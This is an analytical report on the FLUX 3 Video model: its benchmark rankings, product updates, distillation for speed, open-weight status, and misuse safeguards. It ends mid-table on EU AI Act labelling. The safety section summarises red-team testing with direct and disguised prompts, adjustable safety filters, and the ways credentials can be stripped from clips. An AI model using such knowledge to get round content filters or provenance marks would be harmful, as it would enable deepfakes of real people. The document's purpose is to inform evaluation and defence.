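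A developer knows what its model does well, so its choice of prompts can affect the ratings. BFL named facial expressions, sounds that match physical events, and multilingual speech as strengths of FLUX 3. A prompt set with many talking faces would therefore favour it, even if the raters were honest.

The July figures also fit poorly with public votes on the same rivals. If FLUX 3 led Seedance by 14 points and Kling by 70, Seedance should have led Kling by about 56, a win rate of 58%. In early August, invideo found Seedance 112 points ahead of Kling in Artificial Analysis' ranking for text-to-video with sound, a win rate of 66%. BFL's raters evidently saw less difference between the two than the public did. Different prompts could explain this, or BFL's raters could have found it harder to decide. Either way, BFL's percentages are a poor guide to how another audience would vote.

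Black Forest Labs repeated the exercise for the August release, comparing every model with every other. FLUX 3 Video scored 1,135 in text-to-video, where the company claimed first place "by a solid margin". According to 凤凰网, it scored 1,051 in image-to-video. The two scores can't be compared because each task has its own scale.

In image-to-video, BFL reported a tie with Seedance 2.0 and wins against all other leading models. In the same post, BFL wrote that raters preferred FLUX 3 for both tasks, which overstates the result if one task ended in a tie. 凤凰网 went further and reported that FLUX 3 had beaten Seedance 2.0. BFL again did not disclose the raters, prompts or number of comparisons. Three days after the release, invideo described the model's standing against Seedance and Kling as "independently unknown".

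### Arena: level with the leaders in text-to-video

Arena, until recently called LMArena, runs a website where anyone can compare AI models. It reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, most of them not about video. *Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Video Model Ranks #2 on Text-to-Video Arena*, a Daily News item from a news aggregator, reported that an updated FLUX 3 Video had taken second place with 1,496 points, 16 behind Google's Gemini Omni Flash. By the formula above, viewers would prefer Google's model in 52.3% of comparisons.

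In Arena's *text to video* ranking of 7 September, BFL was fourth:

| Place | Developer | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,515 ± 15 | 1,777 |
| 2 | Google | 1,511 ± 10 | 21,934 |
| 3 | Alibaba | 1,494 ± 19 | 1,167 |
| 4 | Black Forest Labs | 1,494 ± 17 | 1,290 |
| 5 | SpaceXAI | 1,491 ± 19 | 1,195 |
| 6 | ByteDance | 1,482 ± 12 | 4,066 |
| 7 | ByteDance | 1,479 ± 8 | 52,864 |
| 8 | MiniMax | 1,462 ± 10 | 7,648 |

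The aggregator's report of an earlier second place is credible, although the September ranking can't prove it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash joined the ranking on 27 August and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 on 4 September. These are almost certainly the Google and Alibaba models with few votes in the table. Without them, BFL would be second, 17 points behind Google's older model.

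FLUX 3's second place was a statistical tie with first, because the two models' combined margin of error, √(17² + 10²) or about 20 points, is larger than the gap between them. Arena put BFL's true rank anywhere from first to seventh. FLUX 3's 32-point lead over MiniMax, a Chinese developer whose H3 model BFL had also tested, is larger than the uncertainty and corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Arena's voters put FLUX 3 among the best text-to-video models, but their votes did not confirm the "solid margin" that BFL claimed over the rest.

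They may also have judged a slightly better model than the one BFL released on 4 August. The version Arena added to its image-to-video ranking on 13 August is dated 11 August in its name, and the aggregator's report also mentions an update.

Ranks on Arena change quickly. Arena (2026) listed an OpenAI model in fourth place in March, with 1,367 points. In September, it had the same score but was eleventh, because newer models had entered above it. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly round-up of Arena's rankings, reported that Wan 3.0 had entered the top three in early September, and by mid-November IT之家 listed it in eighth place. FLUX 3 had the same score as Wan 3.0 in September and about as many votes, so its fourth place was just as provisional.

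### Artificial Analysis: eighth in image-to-video

The image-to-video results are less favourable. FLUX 3 was eighth on 26 October in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking for clips with sound. Its score was 1,086 (95% interval 1,070 to 1,102), based on 4,170 samples. The table compares it with some other models in the ranking.

| Place | Model | Score | Samples | Expected win rate for FLUX 3 |
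|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1,140 ± 16 | 4,209 | 42% |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 ± 17 | 3,688 | 43% |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 ± 17 | 3,368 | 43% |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1,127 ± 16 | 5,144 | 44% |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 ± 18 | 2,799 | 45% |
| 8 | FLUX 3 | 1,086 ± 16 | 4,170 | – |
| 9 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,067 ± 17 | 3,463 | 53% |
| 10 | HappyHorse 1.1 | 1,061 ± 17 | 4,597 | 54% |
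| 13 | Veo 3.1 (Google) | 1,028 ± 17 | 3,499 | 58% |
| 18 | Kling 3.0 Pro | 1,000 (fixed) | 5,211 | 62% |

The top seven models, including BFL's later FLUX 3 Max in second place, are too close together to rank with confidence. FLUX 3 is in a group of its own below them. Its interval ends at 1,102 and Seedance 2.0's begins at 1,103, so these voters preferred Seedance 2.0, which BFL's raters had judged equal to FLUX 3. The voters also preferred MiniMax H3, which BFL said FLUX 3 had beaten.

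These differences are small in practice. Someone comparing FLUX 3 with Seedance 2.0 would still prefer FLUX 3 in 45 cases out of 100. *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a guide on a vendor's blog, advises treating models within 30 to 50 points of each other as tied. That is sensible for choosing a tool, but the guide also calls small gaps "noise", and whether a gap is noise depends on the number of votes. With thousands of samples for each model, a 35-point gap is probably real, though many users would never notice it.

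BFL's ratings agree more closely with the independent votes for weaker rivals. FLUX 3 ranks above HappyHorse, Grok and Kling here, as it did in July. Four of the seven models above it came out in August or later, too recently for BFL to have tested them. But Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3 were already available, and both rank above FLUX 3. Based on independent votes, "state of the art" was therefore a fair description of FLUX 3's text-to-video in August, if it means one of several models at the top, but too generous for its image-to-video.

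### Why the rankings differ

Sound can change how models rank. In June, before FLUX 3 was available as a product, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse 1.0 were tied at 1,211 points in the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from Artificial Analysis. In Artificial Analysis' silent ranking, HappyHorse 1.0 led by 84 points, equivalent to a 62% win rate. In August, invideo noted that HappyHorse 1.1 did better than 1.0 with sound but worse without it. FLUX 3 generates picture and sound together, so a silent ranking covers only part of its output.

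The rankings also rely on different voters. In August, Artificial Analysis used public votes for its image-to-video ranking. By October, it was using only "validated private evaluators" for clips with sound. Arena still relies on its users. In December 2025, they had to generate and judge videos on a Discord server, according to LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025). The server probably attracted enthusiasts more than film editors or advertisers. Private evaluators may watch more carefully, but they are a smaller group and may have similar tastes.

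Voters also have habits unrelated to quality. In some of its chatbot comparisons, Arena found that people favoured the answer on the left. It now corrects for this in its text, vision, search and document rankings, but does not list video among them. Randomising which model appears on the left would stop this habit from favouring one of them, but the habit would still push win rates towards 50%.

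Arena's users can ask for whatever they like, while Artificial Analysis uses a prepared set of prompts and images. A model that is excellent at talking faces but mediocre at landscapes can move several places in a ranking when the mix of prompts changes. Artificial Analysis is preparing a new image-to-video ranking with prompts sorted by use and capability, so its order may change even if the models stay the same.

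The effect of resolution is harder to judge. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, models run at 1080p where they offer it, whereas BFL used 720p in July. FLUX 3 makes 1080p clips by upscaling, so votes at that size reflect the upsampler as well as the generator. Higher resolution doesn't guarantee more votes, however, since the MiniMax model at the top of the image-to-video ranking was running at 768p.

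All these companies also rate complete services, not just the network. FLUX 3's service expands every prompt before generation, so a user who types five words and likes the lighting is partly rating the expansion. Arena lists some versions with such additions separately, including an "agent" version of Grok Imagine Video that it added on 5 September. How a model is accessed can also affect its score. Arena had tested two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 image model through the reseller fal, and in August it replaced those scores with scores from the models' own endpoints.

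Rankings also differ in how they treat blocked requests. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, gives zero points when a model can't produce a clip because of content filters, limits on showing real people, or a maximum length. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reported SuperCLUE's image-to-video results of 23 October, which include six models from the Artificial Analysis ranking. Five are in the same order in both: MiniMax H3, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, Wan 3.0, Grok and Kling. Seedance 2.5 is second of the six in the Artificial Analysis ranking but ties with Kling for fifth in SuperCLUE's, and 快科技 names it among the models that lost points to such restrictions. FLUX 3 was not in these results, but it also has content filters. Votes based only on finished clips don't capture refusals, which would matter to a business that often films real people.

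### What a preference vote leaves out

A voter judges how a clip looks and sounds, usually after watching it once and with no real recording for comparison. The Physics-IQ researchers found in 2025 that visual realism was unrelated to physical understanding, so a model can rise in a preference ranking without getting better at predicting what happens next. If two clips show a glass falling off a table, voters may prefer the one with prettier light even though its glass falls too slowly.

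Votes also reveal little about how well users can control a model. A customer who has approved a storyboard wants the clip to follow it, but voters haven't seen the storyboard. In August, Google's Veo 3.1 ranked only eleventh in text-to-video with sound, yet invideo still recommended it for scenes with carefully designed sound because filmmakers can direct it precisely. invideo earns money when customers use several models, so it has a reason to play down a single ranking, but its argument is sound. Text-to-video votes don't reflect FLUX 3's strengths in control, such as its ten timed keyframes and ability to continue existing footage, or its lack of the visual references that Seedance has.

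invideo describes the public contests as comparisons of eight-second clips, so, like BFL's July ratings, they don't test FLUX 3's full 20-second clips or sequences of several clips. Voters also don't pay for the clips, so a low price doesn't improve a model's ranking.

An average win rate also doesn't show how much a model's results vary. If one model always made decent clips, and another made a brilliant clip half the time and an unusable one otherwise, each would win half of their comparisons and they would have the same Elo score. The steady model would suit someone who needs a usable clip at the first attempt, but the erratic one would suit someone who can make four cheap drafts and keep the best, since the chance that all four are unusable is only one in 16. FLUX 3's draft mode is suited to making several drafts this way, but none of the published scores show how much its clips vary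 between attempts.

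## September to December 2026: editing, higher resolution, a faster version and open weights

When Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3 in July, it promised four products built on the same model. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3 capable of generating images* listed them as FLUX 3 Video, FLUX 3 Image, FLUX 3 Action and FLUX 3 Dev, a version with open weights. The company planned to release them over "the next few weeks and months", each after a period of early access. In August, it added that users would be able to make videos from combinations of image, video and audio references.

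By early December, BFL had released three of the four products. Dev and the references were still missing.

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Video | Available since 4 August |
| FLUX 3 Action | Available since 22 September, with open weights |
| FLUX 3 Image | Available since the start of October |
| FLUX 3 Dev | No sign of a release |
| Video from combined references | Still marked "Soon" in November |

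The references matter most to people who make videos, because it is hard to keep a character the same across several clips without them. BFL called its August post "Part 1" but doesn't seem to have published a "Part 2". FLUX 3 Video instead gained an editing tool, larger output sizes and a faster version, none of which BFL had named in August.

FLUX 3 Image generates and edits still pictures. Its successor, FLUX 3.1 Image, followed on 3 December and takes about three seconds for a one-megapixel picture, according to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026).

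### Changing part of an existing clip

On 10 September, BFL released FLUX Video Edit, which changes only the part of a clip that the user names. The user sends a video of up to 15 seconds with a written instruction. The example instruction in BFL's documentation is to remove the pedestrians and add pigeons around a fountain.

The August version of FLUX 3 Video couldn't change one detail of a clip and keep the rest. To fix a detail, users had to rewrite the prompt and generate the whole clip again, which also changed the actors' movements and the camera's path. Draft mode keeps the movement but doesn't accept a new instruction.

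Editing is also much cheaper than generating a new clip. At the launch price of $0.03 a second, editing a ten-second clip once costs $0.30, compared with $1.70 for a new clip at 720p. A new draft costs twice as much as an edit.

BFL demonstrates the tool with twelve edits of one clip. These give a good idea of the range of instructions it can follow, but BFL could have chosen a clip that suits its model, and selected examples don't show how often edits fail. A better test would use many clips, including some with fast movement or crowds, and measure whether the requested change appeared and how much the rest of the picture changed.

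The second of these is difficult for any editor that works on compressed video. The autoencoder compresses the whole clip, including the parts that should stay the same, so a brick wall or a small sign may lose some fine detail even if the generator doesn't change it. One solution is to copy the original pixels back into the unedited areas. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a step in the company's API, called pixel restoration, that does this for still images. In a video, though, the boundary between edited and unedited areas moves from frame to frame, and an edit can affect more than the named object. For instance, removing a pedestrian also means removing the shadow and any reflection in a shop window.

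FLUX 3 Video can generate 20-second clips, but the editing limit is 15 seconds, so users have to split a full-length clip in two before editing it. This works for removing a logo, but if users ask for pigeons to be added, the pigeons may differ between the two halves.

The amount of computation required could explain the limit. BFL's image editor Kontext appends the tokens of the input image to those of the image it is generating. If Video Edit does the same, it has to process the source clip and the new clip together. With the compression assumed earlier, 15 seconds of video makes 324,000 tokens, so two such clips make 648,000, 50% more than a new 20-second clip. The low price then implies that BFL saves computation elsewhere, which would fit the tool's name in the documentation, "FLUX Video Edit [fast]".

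### Output up to 4K

In August, users could choose between 720p and 1080p. By early November, BFL had added two higher resolutions, up to 4K. A widescreen 4K clip is 3,840 by 2,176 pixels, 16 rows more than standard 4K.

The generator still works at 720p, and the video upsampler that makes 1080p clips also produces the two new sizes. A 4K frame has about nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so the upsampler has to add most of the detail. If a sign in the background is illegible at 720p, the upsampler fills in letters that may be wrong.

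Generating video directly at 4K would take far more computation. At the same compression, about nine times as many pixels means about nine times as many tokens and more than 80 times as many pairs of tokens for the attention layers to compare. A still picture needs much less computation because it has only one frame, and FLUX 3 Image can generate 4K pictures without a separate upscaler.

Drafts remain at 720p, and users choose the final resolution when they turn a draft into a finished clip, so they can see the shot before deciding whether to pay for 4K. Finished clips are 1080p by default, and users who want the cheaper 720p have to select it.

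### FLUX 3 Max

FLUX 3 Max followed on 19 October. The company fal, which resells FLUX 3 Video, made it by training BFL's model further and speeding it up. According to fal, Max makes a 10-second clip in about 12 seconds. Segmind, another reseller, said that turning an ordinary FLUX 3 draft into a finished clip takes about 111 seconds. The two figures may refer to clips of different lengths and sizes, but Max is almost certainly several times faster.

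Max is also cheaper. Artificial Analysis listed it at $2.55 per minute of video in late October, the lowest of the 22 prices in its image-to-video ranking. At launch, BFL charged $10.20 per minute, four times as much, for FLUX 3 Video at 720p, the resolution at which Artificial Analysis tested Max. A FLUX 3 draft cost $3.60 per minute, which was still more than a finished clip from Max.

Four ten-second clips from Max cost $1.70 in total, the same as one ten-second clip from FLUX 3 Video at 720p, so a user can make four finished clips and keep the best one instead of drafting first. Draft mode is still useful for people who want the original model's output or a size that Max doesn't offer.

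fal had done something similar with another company's model in August. H3 Max is its version of MiniMax H3. fal says that its research team trained the model further while its engineers worked on speed, and that H3 Max makes a five-second clip in under three seconds. That is about 35 times the throughput of MiniMax's own service. Per second of video, H3 Max is about twice as fast as FLUX 3 Max, although longer clips take disproportionately more computing, so part of this difference may come from clip length.

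### How developers make video models faster

The time to generate a clip is roughly the number of steps from noise to video, times the number of network runs per step, times the duration of each run. Developers can reduce all three.

Cutting the number of steps usually speeds up generation the most. An ordinary flow-matching model needs many short steps because its first predictions average over all the clips that might fit the noise. Distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the results of the first, the teacher, in fewer steps.

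The earlier example with two data values, 2 and −2, shows why this works. After ordinary training, a single jump from the noise value −1 ends at 0, halfway between them. But a trained teacher that starts at −1 and takes many small steps always ends at −2. If the student trains on the teacher's results, it sees −1 only with −2. The velocity it has to learn is

−1 − (−2) = 1

and a single jump of −1 − 1 ends at −2, the same place that the teacher reached.

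With real video, a slight change in the noise can lead to a very different clip, so a single jump is hard to learn and developers often use a few steps instead. FastVideo, a project that speeds up open video models, has published a version of MiniMax H3 that takes four steps. On the scale used earlier, where t = 1 is pure noise and t = 0 is clean video, the network runs at t = 0.999, 0.749, 0.5 and 0.25. FastVideo warns users not to change these values, because the student has only learned to jump from them. The project replaced the transformer but kept MiniMax's text encoder and the autoencoders for video and audio.

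Another form of distillation trains the student until its clips, as a group, look like the teacher's, without requiring it to match each clip. This can produce sharp results in very few steps, but the student may learn to make only a narrow range of clips, with less movement. If fal used such a method, four attempts with Max would resemble each other more than four attempts with the original model, and choosing the best of four would help less.

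Classifier-free guidance doubles the number of runs per step, but a student can learn to produce the guided result in a single run, as a faster version of FLUX 3 Action does. A model that takes 50 steps with guidance runs 100 times per clip, while a student that takes four steps without it runs four times.

Engineers can also shorten each run, for example by storing numbers with fewer digits, skipping less important comparisons in the attention layers, or spreading the work over more chips. The first two methods can slightly reduce quality. Adding chips doesn't affect quality, but it makes each clip more expensive unless the chips are used efficiently.

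In Black Forest Labs' own image models, generation time is nearly proportional to the number of steps. The company released FLUX 3 Image Klein in a base version that takes 50 steps and a distilled version that takes 16. On the same type of NVIDIA chip, the base version generates a picture in 1.7 seconds and the distilled version in 0.55 seconds. Both the steps and the time fall by a factor of about 3.1.

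fal doesn't appear to have published how it made FLUX 3 Max. Its speed and price would fit a distilled model, but faster engineering could account for part of both. Without the method, users can't tell in advance which kinds of clip lost quality in exchange for speed, so independent ratings are more useful than usual.

### How FLUX 3 Max ranks

On 26 October, a week after the release, FLUX 3 Max was second in Artificial Analysis' ranking for image-to-video with sound. It scored 1,138 points, with a 95% interval of 1,123 to 1,153, based on 5,054 samples. MiniMax H3 was first with 1,140 points and an interval of 1,124 to 1,156.

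H3 and Max are statistically tied, since the two-point gap between them is well within the combined margin of error of about 22 points (√(15² + 16²)). Even if the gap is real, H3 would be expected to win only 50.3% of direct comparisons with Max, and Artificial Analysis would need more than 100,000 of them to distinguish that from an even split. Artificial Analysis puts Max's true rank anywhere from first to sixth.

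The improvement over the original FLUX 3 is much clearer. Max leads it by 52 points, more than twice the combined margin of error, and would win about 57% of comparisons. In August, BFL claimed that FLUX 3 tied with Seedance 2.0 in image-to-video, but independent voters didn't confirm this. Their votes do show a tie for Max, whose 17-point lead over Seedance 2.0 is within the margin of error.

The faster, cheaper version's better result is surprising, since speeding up a model usually lowers its quality somewhat. fal's additional training may have taught the model to make clips that viewers prefer. But Artificial Analysis dates the original FLUX 3 in its ranking to July, and BFL has updated the model since. If fal started from a later version, some of the improvement came from BFL. H3 Max did not improve similarly. It came first in fal's own ratings, but in Artificial Analysis' ranking it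 was 15 points behind the original H3, again within the margin of error.

The leading models differ far more in price than in quality. Seedance 2.5 had the same score as Max but cost $34.12 per minute, over 13 times as much. The prices aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis lists prices for 1080p video but tested Max at 720p. Even so, in late October, anyone who needed many short clips from still images had little reason to pay for Seedance unless they also needed its longer clips or its references.

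Artificial Analysis ranked Max fourth in text-to-video. It did well on prompts that test physics and less well on those that test camera control and human anatomy.

The physics result fits BFL's claim that FLUX 3 learned how the world behaves, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because voters have no recording of the real event to compare with the video. The result also reflects fal's training, so it is harder to credit to BFL's original training.

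For many users, the weaknesses matter more. A director who wants the camera to move slowly around a dancer needs accurate camera control and a body whose limbs stay intact. Max is better suited to shots of a drink being poured or a wave breaking.

### Which FLUX 3 weights are open

fal could train FLUX 3 further only because it had access to the weights. The public doesn't. By early December, BFL had opened the weights of a robot model and a small image model, but not those of the video generator.

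| Model | What it makes | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Video | Video with sound | Closed |
| FLUX 3 Max | Video with sound | Closed |
| FLUX 3 Action | Robot movements and short video predictions | Open, 7 billion parameters |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Still images | Open, 5.6 billion parameters |
| FLUX 3 Image and 3.1 Image | Still images | Closed to the public, though BFL offers companies licences for FLUX weights |
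| FLUX 3 Dev | Not specified in August | Not released |

In October, gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) reported that open weights for the image model would follow within weeks. BFL kept to that schedule by releasing Image Klein on 15 October. Klein is smaller than the full FLUX 3 Image, and BFL has not presented it as the promised open-weights Dev version. The August post doesn't specify whether Dev will generate video or only images.

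FLUX 3 Action is the closest thing to it so far. Black Forest Labs derived it from the FLUX 3 backbone and published the weights with code and an account of the training. It predicts video along with movements, but only about two seconds at a time, and BFL adapted it to robot cameras. It is more useful to researchers studying what FLUX 3 learned than to filmmakers. According to Le Fil IA, it needs a graphics card with 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Image Klein can run on a card with eight gigabytes.

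The weights alone don't provide the whole service either. Move the Needle notes that BFL trained Klein on detailed descriptions and recommends using its tool to expand short prompts. BFL's API expands prompts and restores unedited pixels, while people who run the model themselves have to set up similar steps. The same would probably apply to an open video model, since FLUX 3 Video also expands every prompt.

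BFL released Klein under a new licence, the FLUX Kommunity License. Le Fil IA reports that Action has the same licence and that it excludes commercial use. That site publishes AI-written articles without human review, so the licence itself is a safer source. If the report is right, BFL has become stricter. In the previous generation, the smallest model, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, was free for commercial use under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to BFL's *Can I use the API for a commercial application?*. Only the larger 9B version required a commercial licence.

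Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* let paying customers run models branded "FLUX [dev]" on their own servers and create modified versions. Neither Action nor Image Klein has "dev" in its name, so a company that wants to sell a product based on either should ask Black Forest Labs which terms apply.

### Open rivals

Customers who want to run a video generator on their own computers already have good alternatives. MiniMax H3, which led the image-to-video ranking with sound in October, has open weights. In Artificial Analysis' ranking of silent clips, it scored 1,356, only 12 points behind the leader, Google's Gemini Omni Flash. Two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 were the next best open models, with 1,275 and 1,253. The higher-scoring version takes only four steps, further evidence that a faster model doesn't have to look worse.

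Open weights made both faster versions of H3 possible. FastVideo used them to build and publish its four-step model for anyone to use, and fal used them for a commercial service. With FLUX 3, only companies that have an agreement with BFL can do this kind of work. But H3 is less open than Klein in one respect, because MiniMax released a distilled version without the original, while BFL published both versions of Klein. Developers have asked for the original H3 because a distilled model is harder to train further without losing its speed or quality.

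Other open video models include LTX-2.5, from the Israeli company Lightricks, and MAGI-2. Open models aren't always free for businesses. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences, has the terms for LTX-2, the predecessor of LTX-2.5. They allow free use for any purpose, with some restrictions, but organisations with annual revenues of $10 million or more need a paid licence for commercial use. A small studio can build a product on LTX-2 without paying, whereas the licence reported for BFL's open models would require even a one-person business to make a separate agreement. The terms for LTX-2.5 may differ from those for LTX-2.

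Running an open model isn't necessarily cheaper. Artificial Analysis listed MiniMax's own service for H3 at $4.80 per minute, nearly twice the price of FLUX 3 Max, and a company that hosts H3 itself pays for the hardware even when it's idle. Control and privacy are stronger reasons to use an open model. A film studio can keep unreleased footage on its own servers, train the model on its characters, and use the same version for years.

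These rivals weaken the commercial case for keeping FLUX 3 Video closed, because customers who insist on hosting a model themselves can choose one that viewers rate at least as highly. But BFL earns about half its revenue from paid usage, and if it released the weights, anyone with enough hardware could offer the same model at a lower price. BFL also couldn't withdraw the weights if people used them to make harmful videos.

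## Safeguards against misuse and the labelling of synthetic video

FLUX 3 Video can generate lip-synced speech and news-style captions, and it can continue real footage. These features are useful for advertisements and films, but they could also help someone fake a politician's statement, impersonate a relative to commit fraud, or make a sexual video of a person without their consent. The most serious risk is sexual material that shows children.

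BFL and its partners can refuse such requests as long as the video model runs only on their servers. But BFL has released the weights of several image models, and research on those models suggests what happens once anyone can modify a model.

### What people made with BFL's image models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied modified image models that anyone can download from Hugging Face and Civitai. Most are LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an existing model a new subject or style. The paper found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Some of the people imitated were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

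The team, based at the Oxford Internet Institute, then examined 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Made to imitate a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Share of these that imitate women | 95% | 97% |
| Downloads of these from Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux variants were about four times as likely to imitate a real person. They had nearly as many downloads after about four months as the Stable Diffusion variants had after two years.

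Uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, the month BFL released FLUX.1. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to Flux's better pictures and cheaper customisation. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because easier training tools may also have contributed. The team judged variants by their names and descriptions and generated no pictures, so the figures show what people prepared to make, not how many images they made. Only 130 of the 1,271 Flux variants pointed to sexual use, all of them imitating women who appear in adult content. That count may be too low, because uploaders have a reason to hide that purpose.

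*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), an analysis of more than 40 million images and 230,000 models on Civitai, also found a disproportionate rise in sexual content and in deepfakes, particularly of women.

Hawkins and colleagues found no model variants made for photorealistic pictures of children. Civitai looks for such models and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload ones built for child abuse material, which suggests that a platform can keep out much of what it searches for. Civitai has updated its policy since the study, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*.

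The two studies show that many people want to imitate real women without their consent, and that they used BFL's earlier models to do it. Neither study counted videos or voice imitations, so they can't show how much harm FLUX 3 Video adds.

### How BFL tested the model

Black Forest Labs (BFL) described its safeguards for FLUX 3 Video in two sentences of its August release post. It said it applies several layers of mitigation before, during and after release. Before the launch, it worked with Cinder, a trust-and-safety company, to evaluate the model across all the kinds of input and output it supports. The evaluation covered risks including non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. BFL didn't publish any results, including the number of attempts or the share that produced a harmful clip.

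It had been more open about its previous generation. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), published in February, describes Cinder's tests of five FLUX.2 image models and explains the layers:

- Before training, BFL filters pornography and known child abuse material out of the data.
- After the main training, it trains the model further to suppress certain concepts.
- On its own services, it filters requests and results.
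- After release, it looks for misuse, asks websites to take down offending material and may ban users.

For the first layer, BFL works with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that fights child abuse material online. BFL joined in March 2025 and gained access to the charity's specialised tools (IWF, 2025).

Cinder tested the models with nearly 4,000 prompts, both direct and disguised, some with uploaded pictures, and people judged the results. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, and the additional training had removed 77–98% of those in earlier versions.

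BFL paid for these tests. It published failure rates only relative to that of the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so outsiders can't tell how often an attack succeeded. The comparison is still useful because Cinder ran the same evaluation on the rival models.

It is limited evidence about FLUX 3 Video, however. A 20-second clip has 480 frames, and only a few of them may be harmful. The harm can also be in the words or the voice while every frame looks harmless. The August evaluation also came before two products that need their own tests. FLUX Video Edit changes existing footage, which may show real people, and fal trained FLUX 3 Max further, which could have weakened or strengthened the effects of BFL's safety training.

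### Filters that developers can adjust

Black Forest Labs (BFL) filters both inputs and outputs. Its *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* explains the two kinds of refusal. "Request Moderated" means a filter flagged the prompt or an uploaded image before generation began, while "Content Moderated" means a filter flagged the result, which BFL then withholds. BFL does not charge the user in either case.

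Developers can adjust the filters with a setting called safety tolerance, which runs from 0 (strictest) to 4, with 2 as the default. They can't always get the level they ask for. According to Black Forest Labs' *Generate a video with FLUX 3*, sexual content never gets more than level 3 and hateful content never more than level 2. The context of a request can also make the filter stricter. Comfy's *API Reference for FLUX 3 Video* adds a limit of 2 for any request with an uploaded image or clip. The level that applies is therefore the lowest of the level requested and the limits that fit the request:

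| Request | Level requested | Highest level applied |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, neither sexual nor hateful | 4 | 4 |
| Text only, sexual content | 4 | 3 |
| Text only, hateful content | 4 | 2 |
| Any content with an uploaded photo or clip | 4 | 2 |
| Any content | 0 | 0 |

A developer who makes an app for children can set the filter to level 0. When a request includes a photo, nobody can make the filter less strict than its default. BFL doesn't define what each level allows, so developers have to find out by testing. It also hasn't published how often the filters miss harmful requests or block harmless ones, such as those for a medical film or a war documentary.

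### Photos and recordings of real people

The stricter limit applies to every upload, whether it shows a real person, a drawing or an object. A filter can detect nudity in a picture, but not whether the person shown agreed to the picture's use. The API has no field for proof of consent, so BFL relies on its rules instead.

Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy*, revised on the day of the release, forbids sexual, degrading, defamatory, fraudulent or misleading realistic videos of real people unless the person shown has given "verified, documented, and informed consent". It also forbids unlawful use of someone's voice or likeness, and any use for political campaigning, even if the campaign labels its videos honestly. It doesn't ban realistic videos of real people in general, so a user may animate a photo of a grandparent for a birthday, but may not make a video of the grandparent endorsing a candidate.

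Such rules give BFL grounds to ban a customer, and they may deter companies with a reputation to lose. They do little against an anonymous user who shares a clip once. Filters are also better suited to catching nudity than false statements, because a video of a man announcing a bank's collapse looks the same whether the news is true, invented for a film or part of a fraud.

BFL may also train its models on what customers send. Its training-data summary for FLUX 3, discussed below, lists prompts and images from API users who did not opt out, but not their video or audio. Anyone who uploads pictures of other people may want to check the opt-out setting first.

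### Watermarks and signed records

Since filters will miss some deceptive clips, viewers also need a way to find out where a clip came from. BFL uses Content Credentials, a standard for signed records from the industry group C2PA. Black Forest Labs' *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs*, updated on 12 August, describes how it attaches them:

1. After generation, BFL computes a hash of the pixels, a short code that changes if any pixel changes.
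2. It writes a record with the hash, the time, the name of the model and a statement that AI made the material.
3. It signs the record with a digital certificate, so that anyone can check that it came from BFL.
4. It stores the signed record in the file.
5. Optionally, it adds an invisible watermark, which can link the file to its record if someone strips the record out.

The record leaves out the prompt and the user's identity. This protects privacy, but a victim can't learn from the file who made the video.

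BFL says it embeds credentials in images and videos. The details are less clear for video, because the list of services covers "all images" and the storage instructions name image formats but not MP4. BFL also describes a hash of the pixels but doesn't mention sound. If the hash excludes sound, someone could replace the speech in a clip and the credential would still appear valid. Customers can check an original file with a free tool such as Content Credentials Verify. Those who use a reseller should do this, because the reseller may have processed the file.

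Credentials work best for people who want to show that a clip is synthetic. A broadcaster that labels its reconstructions, for example, can keep the record intact from the first export to the last. But cropping or compressing a clip breaks the match with the hash, and many websites remove the record when users upload files. Viewers then see "No credential found", as they would for genuine footage from an ordinary phone. So although a valid credential is good evidence that AI made a clip, viewers can't treat a missing one as evidence that the footage is real. The watermark would help, but BFL calls it optional and doesn't state whether FLUX 3 Video clips have one.

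### The European duty to mark synthetic media

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format. The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, two days before BFL opened FLUX 3 Video to all developers.

The EU then gave older systems more time through the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from 2 August. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Usercentrics' *EU AI Act*.

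| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
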